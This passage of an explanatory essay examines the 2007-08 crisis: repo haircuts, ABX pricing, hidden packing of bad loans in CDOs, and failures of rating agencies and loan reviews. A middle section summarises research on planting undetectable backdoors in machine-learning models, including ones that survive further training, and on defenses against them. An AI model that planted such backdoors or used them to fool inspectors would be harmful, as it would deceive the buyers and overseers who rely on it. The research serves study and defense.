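Lenders in the repo market pulled back more gradually. In a repo, a borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, so the bond serves as collateral for a loan. If the lender advances $80 against a $100 bond, the haircut is 20 percent. Gorton and Metrick collected average haircuts on loans between banks.

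| Collateral | First half of 2007 | Second half of 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bonds, AA to AAA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Mortgage securities, AA to AAA | 0% | 1.8% | 17.1% |
| CDOs, AA to AAA | 0% | 8.3% | 53.5% |
| Subprime and other asset-backed securities without a market price | 0% | 7.7% | 68.0% |
| Average of nine types | 0% | 3.9% | 27.2% |

The average haircut reached nearly 50 percent in late 2008, counting collateral that lenders refused as a haircut of 100 percent. Nobody collected complete figures on the market's size, but Gorton and Metrick put it very roughly at $10 trillion. At that size, a 20 percent haircut leaves borrowers $2 trillion short. The rise fits the theory well, because a lender who advances less needs to know less about what the collateral is worth.

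Gorton and Metrick call this a run on repo, but the evidence for a run is weaker in repo than in commercial paper, where Covitz and colleagues could measure the withdrawals. According to *Sizing Up Repo*, haircuts rose less when money market funds lent to dealers than when dealers lent to each other or to hedge funds. The fall in repo lending against private securities was also small compared with the fall in asset-backed commercial paper.

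### Did ABX prices reflect panic or bad mortgages?

Many banks used the ABX to value their own mortgage securities, so an index that fell too far could make a sound bank look insolvent. Stanton and Wallace (2011), in *The Bear's Lair*, argue that the AAA indices did fall too far. One of them stood at about 33 cents on the dollar on June 30, 2009. By their calculation, no default rate could justify that price if lenders recovered more than 34 percent of each bad loan, and they considered even 34 percent far below any recovery rate seen in American mortgages. They also found that price changes were only weakly related to changes in loan performance.

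Gorton (2009), in *Information, Liquidity, and the (Ongoing) Panic of 2007*, gives a reason why an index could stop tracking the prices of its bonds. Traders normally keep the two in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They need borrowed money to do this, and when repo funding dried up, the prices diverged.

Saleuddin (2016), in *Should credit risks be marked to market in crisis?*, used dealers' reports to investors during the crisis to reconstruct what those investors expected. Stanton and Wallace's simple model covered one period and assumed 25 percent of borrowers would repay early, while dealers were assuming 5 to 10 percent a year. Saleuddin extended the model to three years with early repayment of 10 percent. If lenders recovered 20 percent of each bad loan, the AAA tranches took a small loss when 20 percent of loans defaulted each year and lost everything at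 30 percent.

Defaults had reached about 20 percent a year by mid-2008, and recoveries averaged around 30 percent in June 2009. A price of 33 cents therefore implied that conditions would get worse, but dealers expected that too. In June 2008 JPMorgan modeled a slightly later group of bonds and projected that defaults would peak at 25 percent a year, with lenders losing more than 70 percent of each bad loan.

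Saleuddin also built a model of how late payments turn into defaults. It valued one AAA index at 29 in March 2009, when the market price was 25.25. The match is close, but it covers one index on one date, and Saleuddin chose the assumptions years later. In another test, late payments and accumulated losses explained 89 percent of the variation in the price levels of three groups of indices. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any steadily falling price will correlate with steadily rising losses.

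*Revisiting Subprime Pricing Irrationality During the Global Financial Crisis* (Saleuddin and Jansson, 2021) deals with part of that problem by looking at price movements between 2007 and 2013. It found that the condition of the mortgages explained a substantial part of those movements, even after allowing for wider economic conditions.

A price below the expected payoff doesn't prove panic either. Collin-Dufresne (2009), in *Discussion of "The Bear's lair"*, warned against comparing past default rates with the rates that prices imply, because investors want a higher return for risking losses in a general housing slump. The bond with a 20 percent chance of paying only $60 has an average payoff of $92, but a buyer who values a dollar in a slump twice as highly as a dollar in good times would pay about $87 for it.

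The pessimists were right about the lower-rated tranches. Saleuddin and Jansson describe a 2006 deal in which every tranche originally rated from BBB-minus to AA-plus was worthless by February 2010. The AAA indices are harder to judge. They partly recovered after hitting bottom in early 2009, and even Saleuddin accepts that the lowest prices look too low in hindsight. A shortage of funding probably pushed prices below what the mortgages justified, but the mortgages were bad enough to explain most of the fall.

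### The case for keeping buyers in the dark

Dang and colleagues argue that debt people use like money works better with less transparency, contrary to many calls for reform after the crisis. Such debt trades most easily when nobody has private information about it or a reason to seek any. Raising the cost of research, for instance by making the security more complicated, would therefore help. In their example, the bank with $40 of doubtful debt could raise about $13 instead of $4 if the lender had to pay $1 instead of 10 cents to investigate. Partial disclosure can do damage by giving sophisticated traders something to investigate further. Their companion review, *The Information View of Financial Crises* (2020), describes deliberate opacity as a normal feature of money markets.

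The usual reply is that risk builds up when nobody checks. Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez model this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *A good paper and model of (part of) the financial crisis* (2012). When lenders don't examine collateral, firms with poor collateral can borrow too, and output rises. Over time everyone knows less about everyone else, until a small shock makes lenders start investigating and output drops. A planner acting for society would do more research than private lenders do, but would sometimes accept a risk of crisis to get the extra lending. Saleuddin is less tolerant of opacity, and argues that the least rational ABX price was the 100 cents on the dollar that one AAA index still fetched in mid-2007.

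Two assumptions limit how far Dang and colleagues' argument applies to CDOs. Their model treats the quality of the underlying project as fixed, so checking does not affect it. Mortgage lenders could lower their standards when buyers stopped checking, and had done so by 2006. The model also assumes that the seller knows no more than the buyer and cannot learn more. Banks that sold RMBS often had Clayton's loan reviews and did not share them with buyers.

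## Could a seller hide bad loans from a buyer with full data and fast computers?

A seller who knows which loans are bad can choose which securities to put them in. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, asked whether buyers could detect this if they had a complete public list of what every CDO holds. In their model, buyers could do so only with more computing power than any real computer has. The result depends on an unproven assumption, and it is strongest for a type of CDO that few investors bought.

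### Packing bad loans into a few CDOs

Suppose a bank owns loans in N classes. One class might be loans made in New Jersey to borrowers with similar credit scores. In most classes, each loan has an even chance of defaulting, independently of the others. In a few bad classes, every loan defaults. Buyers know roughly how many bad classes to expect, but only the bank knows which they are. The bank has to put all its loans into M CDOs, each holding D loans from D different classes.

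The simplest CDO in the model, a "binary" CDO, pays a fixed sum if defaults stay below a threshold and nothing otherwise. An honest bank assigns loans to CDOs at random, which spreads the bad loans thinly, while a dishonest bank puts extra bad loans into some of its CDOs.

A CDO doesn't need many bad loans to fail, because the number of defaults in a large pool is very predictable. If all D loans are good, about D/2 default, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only √D/2. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, the CDO has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of failing. Replacing a good loan with a bad one adds half a default on average, so 3√D bad loans raise the average to the threshold and give the CDO an even chance of failing. With 6√D bad loans, it almost certainly fails.

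| Loans in the pool (D) | Average defaults if all are good | Threshold | Bad loans for an even chance of failure | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 30 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,150 | 300 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 501,500 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in a shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* for *Communications of the ACM*. In an election with n voters, a bloc of about √n has a good chance of deciding the result if everyone else votes at random.

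### Why the pattern is hard to find

Buyers can't recognize a bad class directly, but they can look for signs of packing in the list of holdings. A buyer can draw the holdings as a graph, with a dot for each class and each CDO, and a line wherever a CDO holds a loan from a class. Random assignment spreads the lines evenly. Packing creates a dense subgraph, meaning a group of classes and a group of CDOs with unusually many lines between them. A large dense subgraph almost never arises by chance, so finding one would expose the bank.

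A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group of classes. But if 20 of 1,000 classes are bad, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20 to check. A computer that checked a trillion groups a second would take about 10²² years.

One faster method is to count how many classes each pair of CDOs has in common, because packed CDOs overlap more than others. Arora and colleagues review this method and several stronger ones, all of which work if the packing is heavy enough. They assume that, below a certain level of packing, no efficient method can tell a packed set of CDOs from a random one. A method is efficient in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

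Cryptographers had already proposed an encryption system based partly on a similar assumption. Still, *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary that Communications of the ACM published with the shorter version, warns that the assumption could be false. The assumption is also stronger than the conjecture P ≠ NP, which says that some problems cannot be solved efficiently even though their solutions are easy to check. So even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that packing is hard to detect.

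The same difficulty hurts honest banks. Nobody knows a simple way for a bank to prove that its CDOs contain no packing.

### What packing could cost

Arora and colleagues measure the damage as a "lemon cost", based on George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. If good cars are worth $1,000 and a fifth of all cars are worthless, buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars then won't sell unless they want the cash badly enough to accept $200 less.

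For CDOs, the lemon cost is the expected payoff with no bad classes minus the expected payoff with 2n bad classes, the most that buyers think possible. The second payoff assumes that the bank has placed the bad loans to do the most damage. If the bank sold the loans without making CDOs, the lemon cost would be n, because each of the 2n bad classes would otherwise have paid half a unit.

The table gives the paper's formulas and their results when each CDO has 10,000 loans and there are four times as many classes as CDOs. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers are rough.

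| What the bank sells | Lemon cost, buyer with unlimited computing | Lemon cost, buyer with a real computer |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | n | n |
| Binary CDOs | n × N/(M√D) = 0.04n | n × √(N/M) = 2n |
| Tranched CDOs | n × N/(MD) = 0.0004n | n × √(N/(MD)) = 0.02n |
| Binary CDO-squared | Almost 0 | N/4, nearly the whole promised payment |
| Tranched CDO-squared | Almost 0 | n × √(N/(MD)) = 0.02n |

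With binary CDOs, a buyer with realistic computing power can be worse off than if the bank had sold the loans directly. Tranching greatly reduces this effect. When defaults pass the threshold, the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO loses only the excess, so a bad loan can't cost investors more than the loan was worth. In this example, the realistic buyer's lemon cost is 50 times that of a buyer with unlimited computing power, but only 2 percent of what it would be without CDOs.

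Arora and colleagues argue that the binary case is still relevant, because even a small loss on a senior tranche can lead to a downgrade, a price collapse and lawsuits. The thin BBB slices inside mortgage CDOs also behaved much like binary securities. Actual deals probably fell between the binary and tranched cases.

The paper also works out what a seller loses when buyers can't rule out packing. It adapts a 2005 model by the economist Peter DeMarzo, in which the seller needs cash and values each dollar of loans it keeps at 90 cents. Suppose the loans would be worth $100 if all the classes were good, and buyers think up to 20 percent of the classes may be bad. The true figure is 10 percent, so the loans are worth $90. If buyers knew this, the seller could sell everything and gain $9. Because they don't know, the seller has to show confidence by keeping part of what it offers, and loses some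 or all of that gain. The last column below applies the model's formula for how much the seller can sell.

| What the seller offers | Seller's loss, as a share of the $100 | Share of the offer sold |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 6.23% | 31% |
| One ideal tranched CDO | About 1% | 100% |
| Many binary CDOs, buyers with unlimited computing | 2.34% | 88% |
| Many binary CDOs, realistic buyers | 8.54% | 6% |

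The market almost shuts down when realistic buyers face many CDOs, and even a seller who has not concentrated bad loans in any of them bears the loss. The 8.54 percent loss is only an illustration, because Arora and colleagues assumed that realistic buyers would value the CDOs at between $60 and $80. With a range of $75 to $80, the same formula gives a loss of about 4.8 percent, which is less than the loss from selling the loans directly.

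### Did sellers do this before 2008?

The mathematics describes what happens as the numbers grow very large, and actual CDOs may have been too small for it to apply. In a CDO of 150 slices, the size that Haldane considered typical, the bank would need about 37 bad slices, a quarter of the pool, for an even chance of failure. The paper's example for CDO-squareds sets the number of CDOs (M) at N^0.8 and the number of assets in each (D) at N^0.3, where N is the number of asset classes. With 150 assets in each CDO, this implies about 18 million asset classes and more than 600,000 CDOs, whereas Cordell and colleagues counted 727 CDOs. Other settings are possible, and Arora and colleagues say most of the effects are already significant when the quantities are in the thousands, but they did not test any actual deals.

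Readers raised this problem in the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Keith Irwin pointed out that computers often solve supposedly intractable problems at the sizes found in practice, and that buyers might need only an approximate answer. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, agreed that they had not studied actual derivatives thoroughly. He expected real deals to be harder to analyze than the simple model, and added that people in the market ran only basic simulations, which would miss the packing anyway.

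Sellers had little need to hide packing so well, though, if buyers weren't looking for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that an investor betting against Goldman Sachs's Abacus deal had helped choose its mortgages without the buyers' knowledge, an allegation that involved no hidden mathematical pattern.

Packing also requires the seller to know which assets are bad. Banks learned some of this from loan reviews, but Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept the top slices of their own CDOs and lost heavily on them. They probably would not have kept those slices if they had known where the worst assets were. Packing matters less when most assets go bad together. Once house prices had fallen far enough to wipe out most BBB slices, spreading the worst ones evenly would have saved few CDOs.

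No trading data show that sellers packed CDOs in this way. Such evidence would be hard to get because many trades were private, and in some versions of the model even buyers who have lost money can't prove that packing caused their losses. Arora and colleagues think the usual explanation of the crisis, faulty pricing models, is probably correct. Their result is better read as a warning that full disclosure might not protect buyers even if the pricing models were right.

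They also mention the possible remedy of assigning loans using random numbers from a trusted public source. This would be difficult for real CDOs because their managers had to satisfy many rules about what they could hold.

### Hidden backdoors in AI models

A company that pays someone else to train an AI model faces a similar problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it kept out of the training data. But the firm may have built in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing it slightly. Ordinary testing won't reveal the backdoor, because such altered applications almost never occur by chance.

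A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A "black-box" inspector can only submit inputs and see the answers, while a "white-box" inspector sees the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved three results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

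| Models covered | Inspection that fails | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse |
| Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features | White-box, including the training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common building block | White-box, including the training data | The planted clique problem is hard |

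The planted clique problem is to find a group of points that are all linked to each other inside a random network. It is closely related to the dense-subgraph problem in the CDO paper. In both white-box results, the dishonest firm uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

These white-box results cover much simpler networks than most modern AI systems. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

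Their own theorem covers networks with many layers if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets anyone with its key find, for any input, a very different input that the model treats as almost the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can do this efficiently.

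No inspector can reliably detect this backdoor, even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, any test's chance of flagging a backdoored model differs from its chance of flagging an honest one by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. When a million numbers are compressed into 100, that limit is about 1 percentage point. An inspector with unlimited power could find pairs of inputs that the model confuses, but honest models have such pairs too, so finding one doesn't show that the model has a backdoor.

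The theory is further from practice for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension that covers some of them, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient to use. Even models built honestly have to contain scrambled programs in that work.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defenses don't require the buyer to detect anything. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider having the firm prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training method. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, unless the buyer supplied them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach doesn't suit a buyer who is also paying for the firm's expertise in designing the training.

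Training the model a little more also won't reliably erase a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest firm can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under standard further training. Buyers can instead try smoothing, which averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input. This works only if the changes that trigger the backdoor are small compared with the alterations. A firm that knows how much smoothing the buyer will use can build a backdoor that needs larger changes.

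Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found methods with stronger guarantees for some tasks. They compare these methods to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with many hours, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, a user can choose a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when asked directly.

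Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the true relationship between inputs and answers has a suitable form. For one class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the methods can produce an entire clean model. For relationships close to a straight-line formula, they can clean the answer to one question at a time. This needs no new training examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But the possible error does grow, in the basic version by a factor of 20 times the number of variables, or 2,000 for a model with 100 variables.

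These guarantees require the buyer to know something about the form of the true relationship and the inputs to follow a known distribution. Buyers of complex models usually can't be sure of either. But the buyer can use a modest random sample to check that the model is accurate enough, without having to trust the firm.

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) studied attackers who manipulate a model's inputs while it is in use. For classifiers, they proved that a defender can neutralize such inputs if and only if it can detect them. For some tasks in which a model generates one of many acceptable outputs, they proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender can neutralize such inputs but cannot detect them.

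### How CDOs and AI models differ

In the CDO model and in the white-box results for AI, a buyer can see everything the seller delivers and still miss the tampering. The seller tampers only with choices that should be random and otherwise follows the expected procedure. Random numbers that the seller can't control would therefore prevent both kinds of tampering.

Packed CDOs fail more often than promised, so their buyers lose money and eventually notice, even if they can't prove why. But a model with a backdoor is about as accurate in ordinary use as one without, and it causes harm only when someone uses the key. The CDO seller also needs bad loans to hide, while a dishonest AI firm can put a backdoor into an otherwise sound model.

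AI buyers have one advantage over CDO investors, because they can ask a model many related questions and combine the answers. A CDO investor's loans are already in the pool, and asking questions doesn't change whether they default.

Both theories are about a seller who has secret knowledge and deliberately cheats. Sampling can reveal careless lending or mediocre AI work if the buyer can afford a competent judge for each sampled item.

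## Why did the checks that buyers delegated fail?

Most buyers of AAA tranches relied on rating agencies, the firms that sampled loans for the banks, and the managers who chose a CDO's assets, rather than hiring their own evaluators. All three groups did some checking, but hardly any of these firms worked out how the mortgages behind a CDO would default together.

### How a CDO got its rating

Agencies rated a CDO in two steps, using a different department for each. One department rated each RMBS using data on its mortgages. Another took those ratings as given and calculated what the CDO's tranches might lose.

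The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) describes both steps at Moody's. For an RMBS, analysts estimated the pool's losses from features such as credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house, then raised or lowered the estimate based on their opinion of the lender. They then compared each tranche's expected loss with a fixed scale. A tranche could earn Aaa, Moody's version of AAA, only if its expected loss over five years was below 0.0016 percent, or $16 on a $1 million bond.

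To rate a CDO, analysts used the ratings of its RMBS slices to estimate how likely each slice was to default and how much investors would then recover. If the manager hadn't finished buying the pool, Moody's modeled a set of identical bonds of the average quality that the documents required. The analysts also had to choose a correlation between defaults. A committee then voted on the rating and could depart from the model's result.

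*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) used 87 interviews to trace where the agencies' correlations came from. Agencies could estimate correlations between companies from share prices or past defaults, but RMBS slices had no share price and had rarely defaulted. An S&P interviewee said the agency had tried to estimate the correlation from data and got no reliable answer. It settled on 0.3 partly because it already used 0.3 for companies in the same industry. Moody's started from 0.22 for subprime RMBS and added 0.1 if two securities came from the same year. Fitch seems to have used 0.55, but its model started afresh each year, which may have made it no stricter than S&P's.

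The choice of correlation greatly affected the estimated risk. In the earlier example, a CDO holds 100 BBB slices, each with a 5 percent chance of losing everything, and its super-senior slice loses money once 39 of them fail. Under the agencies' standard model, a Gaussian copula, the chance of that is about 0.6 percent at a correlation of 0.3, 2.2 percent at 0.5 and 4.6 percent at 0.8. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB slices unprofitable to create.

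In an unused experiment around 2006, the specialists calculated the correlation between BBB slices instead of assuming it. They simulated losses on pools of mortgages and recorded which slices failed together. A correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between mortgages produced a correlation of about 0.8 between slices. MacKenzie says the two-step method counted the benefit of diversification twice, once in rating the RMBS and again in rating the CDO, because each RMBS had already averaged out individual borrowers' bad luck.

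S&P's program could run 500,000 simulations in less than a minute because it did not analyze the mortgages, according to Hardie and MacKenzie. Moody's rated more than two new CDOs every business day in 2006, when structured finance brought in 44 percent of its revenue. From 2000 to 2007, it rated 72,461 RMBS tranches and 5,650 CDO tranches, an average of almost 40 a working day in total.

### The case for honest error

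When S&P adopted a correlation of 0.3 in 2001, the figure looked cautious, partly because subprime RMBS typically made up only 30 to 40 percent of a CDO's pool at the time. One study that MacKenzie cites also found an average correlation of 0.06 between the losses on pairs of mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002. Those were mild years for housing, so the study gave little evidence of how correlated losses would be in a national slump.

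A comparison with CDO-squareds built from company debt also suggests that the agencies' internal organization mattered, not only their fees. One department handled both layers of those deals. It looked through the CDO tranches and analyzed the underlying companies as a single pool. This made the deals less profitable to create, and the market for them stayed small. If the agencies had only wanted as many deals as possible, they would have had the same reason to use a lenient shortcut for these deals.

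The ratings used in the CDO calculation were also badly wrong. MacKenzie compares the default rates that S&P's program assumed in June 2006 with what happened to subprime RMBS issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Original rating of the RMBS slice | Assumed to default within three years | Had defaulted by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.04% | 8% |
| A | 0.09% | 29% |
| BBB | 0.49% | 56% |
| BBB-minus | 0.88% | 67% |

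A higher assumed correlation would have kept the CDO department from turning so many BBB slices into AAA tranches, but it would not have made the slices safer. A gradual loosening of standards does not explain errors this large either. MacKenzie cites a 2009 study by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, which found that the share of an RMBS rated below AAA fell by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, after adjusting for the riskiness of the loans. In a typical deal, that would mean a drop from about 24 to 19 percent, whereas defaults on BBB slices were more than 100 times what S&P had assumed.

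Assumptions about house prices are a more likely explanation. In 2003 Moody's introduced a model for loans to stronger borrowers that simulated 1,250 economic scenarios, in which house prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average. Moody's began using a similar model for subprime loans only in late 2006. That October a sister company, Moody's Economy.com, forecast that national house prices would probably fall in 2007, which would be their first fall since the Great Depression.

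Barnett-Hart (2009), in *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis covering 735 CDOs, also blames the ratings mainly on computer models with poor inputs. The thesis notes that under the standards S&P published in December 2005, a seven-year asset-backed security rated AA-plus had an assumed default rate of 0.168 percent, but a CDO could have a rate of 0.285 percent and still be rated AAA. Putting that security alone into a CDO would therefore have improved its rating.

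But some of the ignorance was deliberate. Frank Raiter, who had rated RMBS at S&P, testified that he was asked to rate securities for CDOs without essential credit information. According to Raiter, the head of CDO ratings wrote: "Any request for loan level tapes is TOTALLY UNREASONABLE!!" The manager objected that most investors didn't have the tapes and couldn't provide them.

Barnett-Hart's main evidence for reliance on models is that CDOs received very similar shares of AAA despite holding very different assets. But a model that responds to the assets should give different pools different shares, so something else must have made the shares similar.

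### Adjustments that favored the seller

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one agency's data on 916 CDOs of various kinds issued from 1997 to 2007. It compares the share of each CDO that the agency's model would allow to be AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. The correlation between the two was only 0.49. To check that the model was reasonable, Griffin and Tang built a simple simulation, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's.

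The agency's adjustments raised the AAA share in 84 percent of cases and added an average of 12.1 percent of the deal. CDOs with the lowest model results gained the most. In the bottom fifth, 42.6 percent of the deal qualified as AAA under the model, but the agency granted 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, the agency granted about what the model allowed, 85.3 percent. This pattern is a better explanation than reliance on models for the uniformity that Barnett-Hart observed.

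Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience and protections such as insurance, which might have justified overruling the model, did not explain the analysts' adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also more likely to be downgraded later. If the analysts had been using sound judgment about things the model missed, those CDOs should have done no worse than others.

The agency also applied its own AAA standard loosely. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007 met its published default standard for that rating, and most of the rest met only the standard for AA. From around April 1, 2007, most new CDOs met the AAA standard exactly. Griffin and Tang estimate that, without the adjustments and the looser standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and worth 20.1 percent less.

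Those results show that the agency bent its rules in favor of sellers, but they don't show why. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang note that the commission had examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including one in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." But the lack of incriminating emails is weaker evidence than it sounds, because analysts wouldn't need to write much about a practice that everyone considered normal.

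Sharma also said that virtually nobody had anticipated the collapse, but prices suggest that some investors had. An index of BBB subprime RMBS had fallen to 67 cents on the dollar by February 27, 2007, while Moody's began downgrading such slices in large numbers only that October. After its first mass downgrade of RMBS on July 10, 2007, Moody's went on to rate another $119 billion of RMBS and $51 billion of CDOs, and gave Aaa to 90 percent and 88 percent of them, respectively. By then the agency knew that its earlier ratings were failing, so innocent error is a poor explanation for the later ones.

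### Shopping for a rating

Agencies gave sellers their rating software for free, so sellers could see how a deal was likely to score before they approached an agency. If the agency's analysts were then too strict, the seller could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

Ratings shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent errors that are equally likely to be too generous or too harsh. If the seller publishes only the highest rating, that rating will on average be too generous by about 0.85 of a typical error. But CDO investors usually expected at least two ratings. A seller who needs AAA from two of the three agencies depends on the middle opinion, which is right on average. Shopping should therefore have done the most damage where one rating was enough.

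In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found suggestive evidence of ratings shopping in a database covering 534 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 and about 30,000 tranches. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades were more severe. Those rated only by S&P did worst. But more than 80 percent of tranches had two or three ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz also blame models that ignored how a national downturn could cause many defaults at once.

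Extra ratings gave buyers little protection. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) compared securities inside 528 CDOs with others that no CDO in its data held. Securities that appeared in both ordinary and synthetic CDOs averaged 2.5 ratings, against 2.1 for those outside CDOs, yet suffered the worst downgrades. A mistake shared by all the agencies explains this better than shopping for the most lenient agency does. Shopping could still have contributed to the mistake if each agency relaxed its standards for fear of losing business. Losing business was a real possibility, since Fitch's share of CDO ratings fell from around 65 percent before 2004 to around 15 percent in 2006 and 2007.

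Rating agencies might also have given large banks softer ratings because those banks brought them more fees. Barnett-Hart found that CDOs from underwriters with a bigger share of the market had more defaults and downgrades, after allowing for what the CDOs held. But in a smaller sample with better data on the holdings, market share no longer reliably predicted how far ratings fell. Big underwriters may instead have been less careful about what they put in their deals, so the result is weak evidence that agencies favored them.

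### What happened to the loans that failed review

Loan reviewers did look at actual mortgages. The former president of Clayton, the firm whose sampling Beal described, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that it was the largest loan-review company in the United States and Europe. According to the Commission's final report, 28 percent of the loans Clayton reviewed from January 2006 to June 2007 failed to meet the required guidelines. The banks waived 39 percent of these failures and bought the loans anyway.

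In a pool of 1,000 loans with a 10 percent sample, 28 of the 100 sampled loans would fail review at those rates. The bank would reject 17 and keep 11. If the sample was typical, about 250 of the 900 unreviewed loans would also have failed review, and all of them would have stayed in the pool.

The banks that paid for the reviews knew the results, but investors apparently did not. Clayton's former president also told the Commission that the firm had offered its findings to the rating agencies, which did not accept them. The Commission concluded that financial firms had sold some mortgage securities without examining them and had sold others knowing they were defective, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*.

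### What CDO managers did for their fees

Investors expected a CDO's manager to protect their interests when choosing its assets. On Wall Street, the typical manager was known as "two guys and a Bloomberg terminal in New Jersey." Hardie and MacKenzie report that one manager earned 0.09 to 0.17 percent a year plus a performance fee of about 0.25 percent, while another estimate put typical fees at 0.45 to 0.75 percent. Managers earned at least $1.5 billion in total from 2003 to 2007, but that was only 0.11 to 0.23 percent of the value of the CDOs, which Hardie and MacKenzie compare with the fees of index-tracking funds.

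Even a management fee of 0.10 percent a year on a $1 billion CDO came to $1 million, enough to pay several analysts. But the fee grew with the amount of money under management rather than the quality of the analysis, so a manager could earn more by launching a second CDO than by studying the first one carefully.

Some managers tried to be selective. One told MacKenzie that his firm avoided RMBS from the lender Ameriquest because it thought Ameriquest had lower standards than competing lenders. But CDOs were buying about 90 percent of new BBB subprime slices in 2005 and 2006, so a slice that one manager refused usually ended up with another. Managers also had to fill their pools to earn their fees, even when they complained about the quality of what was on sale.

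The assets that CDOs bought turned out far worse than their ratings suggested. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer found that securities in CDOs were downgraded at least twice as severely as securities outside CDOs with the same initial rating. CDOs tended to buy securities with higher yields, which are often a sign of risk, but the downgrades were still 50 to 100 percent more severe after allowing for yield and other visible features. A buyer who studied only those features would have missed much of the problem.

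### Would paying the agencies differently have helped?

Until the 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' research. Many critics of the issuer-pays model want investors to choose and pay the agencies again. For CDOs, this would have removed an obvious reason for the agencies to enlarge AAA tranches, to keep rating new deals in late 2007 or to ignore Clayton's findings. A similar argument has begun over who should pay auditors of AI developers.

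Hardie and MacKenzie doubt that it would have been enough, because the agencies faced the same analytical limits as investors. But a few specialists at one agency had found a better correlation out of curiosity, and an agency with a strong reason to get the answer right would have had the resources to do the same.

Investors who paid for ratings would not necessarily have demanded strict ones. American rules required banks to hold five times as much capital against a BBB mortgage security as against one rated AAA or AA, so a bank that wanted a high return with little capital gained from a generous rating, at least until the security failed. The agencies would also have borne little of the cost of a bad rating, whoever paid for it. A securities rule exempted them from liability for misstatements in the documents used to register securities, and courts had accepted that ratings were only opinions.

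Analysis that buyers funded themselves would not necessarily have been better either. AIG used its own models to assess the super-senior slices it insured, and it still needed a government rescue. If the agencies had merely stopped adjusting their models' results, they would have rated fewer tranches AAA, but many of those would have failed too. Even for the weakest deals in Griffin and Tang's study, the model allowed 42.6 percent of a CDO to be AAA, and a tranche of that size is worthless if nearly all the BBB slices backing it lose everything.

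## Why did expert institutions buy without their own analysis?

Some of the largest losses were at banks that built CDOs themselves or employed specialists to buy them. These banks had the resources to examine the securities. Several also overlooked risks in their own contracts, and they could have found these risks without studying the mortgages.

### UBS

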